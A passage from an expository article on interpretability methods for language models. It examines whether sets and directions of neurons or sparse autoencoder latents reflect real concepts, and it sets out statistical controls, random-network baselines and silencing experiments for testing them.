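A small example reproduces part of the argument. It has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are at right angles and have length 1, and an invented category {a, b, c} with a subcategory {a}. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the parent's vector p is the average of its three tokens, (a + b + c)/3, and the child's vector is a. The dot products p · a and p · p are both 1/3, so p · (a − p) is zero, which means p is at right angles to the difference between child and parent. (The post uses the sum of the tokens instead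 of their average, which would give −2.) The same calculation works for any subset of any category, so the right angle can follow from one set lying inside another, whatever the words mean.

The post also points out that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. This could explain why "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". But it does not explain why a parent vector p is at right angles to c − p, where c is the child vector, because that requires p · c to equal p · p. If p and c were random vectors of equal length, the cosine between p and c − p would be about −0.71 rather than near zero.

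Park replied to such criticism by describing new comparisons in the paper's second version. The right angle disappeared when the parents were random, so high dimension alone cannot produce it. It remained when the words were shuffled but the sets kept the same nesting, as expected from the six-token example. The decisive comparison used separate training words for the parent and child vectors, so nesting no longer forced the vectors to agree. The right angle then disappeared for shuffled words but remained for the real ones. The right angle is therefore evidence about meaning only when the two vectors don't share training words.

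Park also used the critics' word lists to estimate separate vectors for "sadness" and "joy", which the critics' plot did not do. The cosine between the "sadness" vector and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, whereas a right angle would give 0. The defence of the polytopes is weaker, because almost any four vectors in a high-dimensional space form a tetrahedron. The prediction that words cluster at the corners is more informative, but Park acknowledges that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed.

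Even a real hierarchy in the vectors may not come from a special mechanism in the model. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, in an idealised tree, this alone makes the main directions of variation separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For a small tree of organisms, an early direction separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in both Gemma-2B and word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence.

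Their model also explains some of the right angles. If the dot product of two word vectors depends only on the distance between the words in the tree, "animal" has the same product with "bird" as with "fish", so it is perpendicular to the difference between them. But the model doesn't make the vector for a single parent word perpendicular to the difference between the parent and child vectors. That would require the parent's product with itself to equal its product with the child, and in the curve fitted to the organism tree these are about 1.97 and 0.57. Park and colleagues build the vector for "animal" from many animal words, so this doesn't directly test their result. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the vectors is real but doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

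### What each kind of mathematics can express

*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten mathematical frameworks by how directly each supports thirteen things people and machines do with concepts. Directions belong to geometry. Set operations are split between logic, which has AND, OR and NOT, and algebra, which includes lattices. In the table, "natural" means the framework has a standard construction for the task, "indirect" means one can be derived, and "added" means the framework needs something from outside.

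| Task | Geometry | Logic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how similar two concepts are | natural | added | indirect |
| Learn a concept from examples | natural | added | added |
| Sort items into categories | natural | indirect | indirect |
| Tell apart two similar concepts | natural | natural | indirect |
| Build a concept from simpler ones | indirect | natural | natural |
| Extract what several cases share | indirect | natural | natural |
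| Derive new conclusions | added | natural | indirect |

These ratings are Shani's judgments, and none of the ten frameworks naturally supports all thirteen tasks. The table is consistent with the difficulties with "dog" and "cat", since vectors make similarity easy to measure but do not determine what a mixture means.

Shani also used nine of the frameworks to sort the same items into categories and compared the results with human judgments. Clustering by distance between vectors matched the human categories for 61% of items, and a concept lattice built from the items' features matched them for 39%. Shani warns against using the scores to rank the methods, because the methods used different data and some were trained on the human categories.

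The classification of "crowbar" depended on the data. Four methods based on word vectors placed it among birds, because its vector had a cosine of 0.735 with "crow" and at most 0.32 with other tools. Methods based on lists of properties placed it among weapons. The four vector methods all used the same misleading input, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

### Choosing between sets and directions

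Sets are better than directions for determining which inputs belong to a concept, or how many do, because a researcher can list a set's members and count the false positives. A direction gives every input a score, so counting members requires a threshold, which causes the same problems as it does for sets.

Directions are better than sets when strength matters. In the invented scores for volleyball and basketball, subtracting the two lists of contributions keeps the ball latent's effect, which set difference removes. A direction also specifies an intervention, such as adding 0.1 times the animal vector, and lets the analyst vary the amount. An analyst with a list of neurons can switch them off, but the list doesn't specify how much to increase each one to strengthen the concept.

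The choice of geometry needs as much care as the choice of threshold. Whitening changes the angles between vectors but not the model's predictions, so two directions can be orthogonal only after whitening. An analyst who uses projection or rejection should therefore report any transformation applied beforehand and check whether the result holds without it.

An analyst can also combine sets and directions by using sets to collect clear examples of baskets and similar non-baskets, fitting a direction that separates them, and adding it to the activations in different amounts. To measure the effect, the analyst can count how many new images have their predicted label change from "shopping cart" to "basket" at each amount, and how many unrelated images also change label.

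## Testing whether a combined set reflects the network

To find out whether a combined set describes the network, an analyst can ask four questions, each harder to satisfy than the one before:

1. Does the combined set predict what happens on inputs that played no part in building it?
2. Does it do better than chance, and better than a set from a network that has learned nothing?
3. Does it survive a change of dictionary (an SAE's collection of latents), for example to a larger one?
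4. Does changing the group's activations change the network's behaviour as expected?

Much of the evidence on combined latents is relevant only to the first question, including the finding that the rules fitted 31% of intersections and almost no differences.

### Union consistency

If latents work like independent labels, a yellow shovel should activate all the latents that are active for "yellow" or for "shovel", and no others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) calls this property union consistency. It uses precision, recall and Jaccard similarity to measure how closely the set of latents active for the combined input matches the union of the sets for its parts.

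For example, suppose one part activates latents {1, 2, 3}, the other activates {4, 5}, and the combined input activates {1, 2, 4, 6}. Three of the five latents in the union are active on the combined input. Precision is 3/4 because latent 6 is not in the union, and recall is 3/5 because latents 3 and 5 are missing from the combined input. The union and the combined input's set contain six different latents, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/6, or 1/2. One third of the first part's latents are lost in the combined input.

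Bolik and colleagues first ran this test on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They gave each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and built each activation by adding the directions of the features present. They then trained ReLU SAEs on these activations. With 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, all three scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1.

The SAEs needed enough latents to score well. With ten features, narrow SAEs had precision close to 1 but lower recall, so combining two features switched off some latents without activating unexpected ones. In 1,000 dimensions, the scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, some SAEs scored well with fewer latents than features.

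An SAE with a single latent that is active on every input would score 1 on all three measures without distinguishing anything. Some very narrow SAEs also scored well in a version of the test that used directions from a real SAE, and Bolik and colleagues suspect that this was because many inputs activated the same few latents. A high score therefore needs to be accompanied by a check that different features have different signatures.

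Top-K SAEs have the opposite problem. Bolik and colleagues point out that they cannot satisfy union consistency, because each new active latent forces another to switch off. If K is 32 and the two parts activate 32 different latents each, their union has 64 latents, but the combined input can activate only 32, so recall is at most 1/2. If the parts share s of their K latents, the limit is K/(2K − s). Such an SAE can pass only if the parts together activate at most K distinct latents, so its failure on other inputs is not evidence about the network.

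### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues then tested real language models, mainly the smallest Gemma 3 model and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. This SAE has no fixed limit on the number of active latents. They wrote 200 sequences of prompts, each starting with a bare noun in the sentence "This is a …" and adding up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. At each step, they calculated the share of the noun's original latents that were no longer active:

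lost-latent rate = |S(noun) \ S(noun with k adjectives)| / |S(noun)|.

Here S is the signature at the noun's position. The rate therefore measures whether the noun keeps its latents, which is one half of union consistency, but not whether the latents for "yellow" are active.

Adding adjectives typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. This share rose with the number of adjectives and usually with depth in the network. Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in larger Gemma 3 models, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The first adjective usually removed the most latents.

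Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. Bolik and colleagues tested this by applying the SAE from the layer where a latent was lost to the activations of all earlier layers. In the middle layers of the small Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active before, usually on the noun. The share was lower in early and late layers. In the layer where they were lost, about 80% of these previously active latents had scores near zero on the noun, and few had clearly negative scores, but in Mistral 7B nearly all had negative scores.

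Bolik and colleagues also tested interference as one possible cause of the losses. Interference occurs when adding one latent's direction lowers another latent's score because the two directions are not at right angles. The researchers simulated this by adding random latent directions to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, this produced substantial losses mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth.

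Feature absorption could also explain the lost latents, because a latent for a specific kind of shovel might replace the general one. The Gemma SAEs, which were trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates to the other SAEs. But the other SAEs were trained on different language models, so the comparison does not rule out absorption.

Whatever their cause, losses on this scale affect an all-of group much more than an any-of group. Suppose an adjective switches off each of a noun's latents with probability 0.4, independently of the others. With three latents, an all-of group would remain active in only 0.6³, or 22%, of cases, and an any-of group in 94%. Real losses are probably not independent, but a group chosen from bare nouns still needs testing on phrases.

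### Should context change the noun?

One reply is that adjectives may rightly change a noun's signature. A language model has to predict how the text continues, and text about an old, rusty shovel may continue differently from text about a shovel in general, so the model does not need to keep a fixed definition of "shovel" at that word. Some adjectives, such as "toy" in "toy gun", even change what the noun refers to.

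Some of the bare noun's latents may also have been unrelated to shovels. A latent for "noun directly after an article" should switch off once an adjective comes between them. This could explain why the first adjective usually causes the largest loss of latents, because it replaces the article as the word before the noun, whereas later additions only replace one adjective with another.

The reply is a reasonable defense of the network, but it does not justify the combined set. Even if the network is right to drop every latent it loses, the latents active on a bare noun do not all stay active in every phrase containing that noun, so an analyst who builds "yellow shovel" by union will predict the wrong signature.

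A further experiment could show how much of the loss reflects meaning by comparing "This is a gun" with "This is a yellow gun", "This is a toy gun" and "This is the gun". If meaning drives the losses, adding "toy" should remove more latents than adding "yellow", and replacing "a" with "the" should remove very few. Bolik and colleagues chose adjectives meant to leave the noun's meaning intact, so their results cannot answer this question.

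### Human categories and typical members

Overlap between signatures could still show which concepts belong together. Bolik and colleagues tested this with data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers compared words by the Jaccard similarity of their signatures, then compared the results with cosine similarity between the model's original activations.

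They first sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. The table shows how well the clusters matched the categories at each method's best layer. The measure is adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The Gemma results are from the SAEs with about 16,000 latents and the highest number of active latents.

| Model | Original activations | SAE signatures |
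|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.439 |
| GPT-2 Small (smaller SAE) | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (smaller SAE) | 0.429 | 0.297 |

Signatures therefore contain information about human categories, but on the whole no more than the activations they come from. They did worse within categories, where the rank correlation between an item's human typicality rating and its signature's overlap with that of the category's name fluctuated around zero for most categories. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a typical bird shares more latents with "bird" than an unusual one does.

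The original activations also failed to reproduce typicality, and signatures tended to overlap more when the original activations at the same layer were more similar. The signatures therefore seem to reflect the network's own similarities, which differ from people's.

### Overlap by chance

Two unrelated groups of neurons usually share a few members. If each contains 50 neurons chosen at random from 1,000, every neuron in the first group has a 5% chance of also being in the second, so the groups share 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 neurons on average. They share seven or more about 1% of the time.

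An overlap of seven neurons would therefore be fairly convincing for one pair of concepts chosen in advance. But 200 concepts form 19,900 pairs, and about 190 of these would share at least seven neurons by chance. An analyst who searches all the pairs and reports the largest overlap needs a much stricter standard.

Chance also affects union and difference. The union of the two random groups has 97.5 members on average, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 47.5 of the original 50. Unrelated groups should therefore produce a large difference, so its size is not evidence that the remaining neurons represent anything distinctive.

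These figures assume that every neuron is equally likely to be chosen. If both groups come from the same 100 very active neurons, they share 25 on average. Random comparison groups should therefore match the real ones in how often and how strongly their neurons are active. Another option is to shuffle the concept labels among the inputs and repeat the whole selection, which shows how much overlap the method produces when the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

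### Knockoffs for individual latents

Searching a large dictionary for members of a group creates the same multiple-comparisons problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses it with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that each imitate one latent's correlations with the other latents but add no information about the label. The method keeps a latent only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff for predicting the label.

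Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. From its 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He then trained one classifier on these latents and their knockoffs, and gave each latent j the score

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the classifier's weight for the latent and β̃_j its weight for the knockoff. If a latent adds nothing, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidental. The method chooses the lowest threshold t that satisfies

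(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

With a threshold of 0.158, 129 of the 512 latents (25%) passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish this, because if two latents contain the same information, the classifier may give all the weight to one and the other will fail. The 10% limit on false discoveries is an average over repeated use of the method, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false discoveries. The limit also depends on realistic knockoffs, and Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, although latent activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

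Knockoffs can help an analyst avoid building a group from latents that only seem relevant, but they do not validate the combination. The 129 latents form 8,256 pairs, and an analyst who searches these for the best intersection could again pick one that only seems relevant. The analyst would need to test the chosen pair on new sentences.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Latents can be easy to describe even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to predict where the latent was active.

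The descriptions often worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, predictions were close to chance. The similar scores therefore seem to depend on each word having a consistent representation, which even a random network can preserve.

Many latents in the random networks responded to a single word. In an untrained version of the largest model, for example, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this with an entropy score, which is low when a latent activates mostly on one or a few tokens. Latents in the random networks tended to have lower entropy than those in the trained networks, where entropy also increased across layers.

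Single-word latents are a particular problem for union. If a random network has one latent each for "robin", "sparrow" and "penguin", their union perfectly selects the three bird words. The network has learned nothing about birds, so the category comes entirely from the analyst's choice of latents.

A shared latent is better evidence of a parent concept, because nothing in a network with random weights and random word vectors would make bird words in particular share a latent. But if the word vectors are trained and only the other weights are random, bird words may already be close together. Comparing the trained network with both kinds of random network would show how much of the parent concept comes from the word vectors and how much from later layers. The comparison should repeat every step for each network, including the choice of latents and the set operation.

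### Changing the dictionary

A combined set may also depend on the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They matched latents by the cosine between their directions, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see whether the reconstruction improved.

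Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they contained information the smaller SAE lacked.

Other latents had counterparts, but the match was not always one-to-one. Sometimes this was due to feature splitting, and sometimes latents had merged, so that one latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate merging with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, so that each image would activate one latent instead of two.

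The choice of dictionary changes which set operation produces a given concept:

| Concept or calculation | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | blue AND square | one latent |
| Blue | one latent | blue circle OR blue square OR blue triangle |
| Latents for "blue square" minus latents for "blue circle" | square | blue square |

With six latents, subtracting one concept's latents from the other's correctly shows that a blue square and a blue circle differ in shape. With nine, the two concepts share no latents, so the subtraction removes nothing and doesn't show how they differ.

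Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the directions of 49,152 existing latents, to express each direction as a combination of simpler parts. It used 2,304 parts, with about four active per latent. The parts of the "Einstein" latent included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model identified the latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

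These parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The decomposition also adds directions instead of intersecting sets. Max Planck was a famous German scientist too, but a latent that responds only to Einstein would not be active on Planck's name.

To test whether a concept stays the same when the dictionary changes, the analyst should therefore compare the inputs it selects rather than the lists of latents. The analyst rebuilds the concept in each SAE from the same examples, applies both versions to new inputs and calculates the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of selected inputs. In the example, "blue AND square" and the single "blue square" latent select the same images, so the concept is the same even though only the first version uses an intersection. A low similarity is harder to interpret, because the smaller SAE may lack the information needed to rebuild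 the concept.

### Silencing a combined group

A set can pass all these tests without affecting the network's output, because later layers may make no use of it. Testing this requires an intervention:

1. Before the experiment, write down which concept the group should affect and which related concepts it should leave mostly unchanged.
2. Silence the group. For neurons, this means setting their activations to zero. For latents, subtract only their contributions from the original activations, so that the SAE's reconstruction error does not affect the result.
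3. Silence random groups from the same layer, matched for size and for how often and how strongly their members are active.
4. Compare the effects on the target, the related concepts and unrelated inputs that played no part in selecting the group.

Suppose we silence a group that should distinguish baskets from carts, and obtain these invented results:

| Group silenced | Baskets recognised | Carts recognised |
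|---|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 88% |
| Basket neurons minus cart neurons | 50% | 80% |
| Matched random group | 85% | 83% |

Silencing the chosen group reduces recognition of baskets by 40 points and of carts by 8, while silencing the random group reduces both by 5. The specific effect is therefore (40 − 8) − (5 − 5) = 32 points. The carts show whether the damage is specific to baskets, and the random group shows how much damage to expect from silencing any neurons of this kind. One random group could be unusual, so the analyst should test many. If the chosen group has a larger specific effect than each of 19 random groups, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20.

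Silencing neurons should have a different effect for each operation. Silencing a parent group built by union should impair all its child concepts more than unrelated ones. For an all-of group built by intersection, silencing any one member should impair the concept. If the network still recognises the concept until every member is silenced, the group is better described as any-of. After a subtraction, silencing the remaining neurons should make the network confuse the target with the comparison concept, for example by calling a basket a cart.

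### Random controls for interventions

A successful intervention does not by itself validate the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a trained procedure selects some of the latents for "Paris" and replaces their values with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages success at changing the target and success at preserving everything else, so an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5.

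In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs had an editing score of 0.72, and SAEs whose latent directions had to stay near random starting points had a score of 0.73. The constrained SAEs also did nearly as well on automated interpretability, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90. Training could still move each direction until its cosine with the starting point fell to 0.8, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 in a direction of length 1. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

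Training therefore helps, but a search through 73,728 latents can find a useful group even when their directions are largely random. Comparing the chosen group with random groups from the same SAE would not reveal this, because the random groups were not chosen by a search. A stricter control is to apply the same selection procedure and set operation to a partly random SAE.

### Which operations have been tested this way

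Difference has the most direct evidence, which comes from experiments where Chen and colleagues silenced language neurons and Namazifard and Galke silenced culture neurons. Intersection has some support from the neurons that all six languages shared, but silencing those caused general damage, which is weaker evidence of a specific shared concept.

Cao and colleagues came closest to testing union in NeurFlow, with the petal and background groups, but they did not combine two child concepts into a parent. A direct test could silence the combined neurons for dogs, cats and horses, then measure how well the network recognizes birds and other mammals, such as whales. If the union represents "mammal", recognition of whales should fall more than recognition of birds. If recognition falls only for dogs, cats and horses, the union is just a collection of three animal concepts.

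All these experiments silenced groups of neurons. Zhang and colleagues tested intersections and differences of activating sets only by predicting new tokens, so it is still unknown whether the network uses these sets. An experiment on an intersection would have to silence two latents only on inputs where both are active, and compare the effect with that of silencing each latent where it is active alone. If the network uses the intersection as a unit, silencing both latents should have an effect that the separate effects do not predict.
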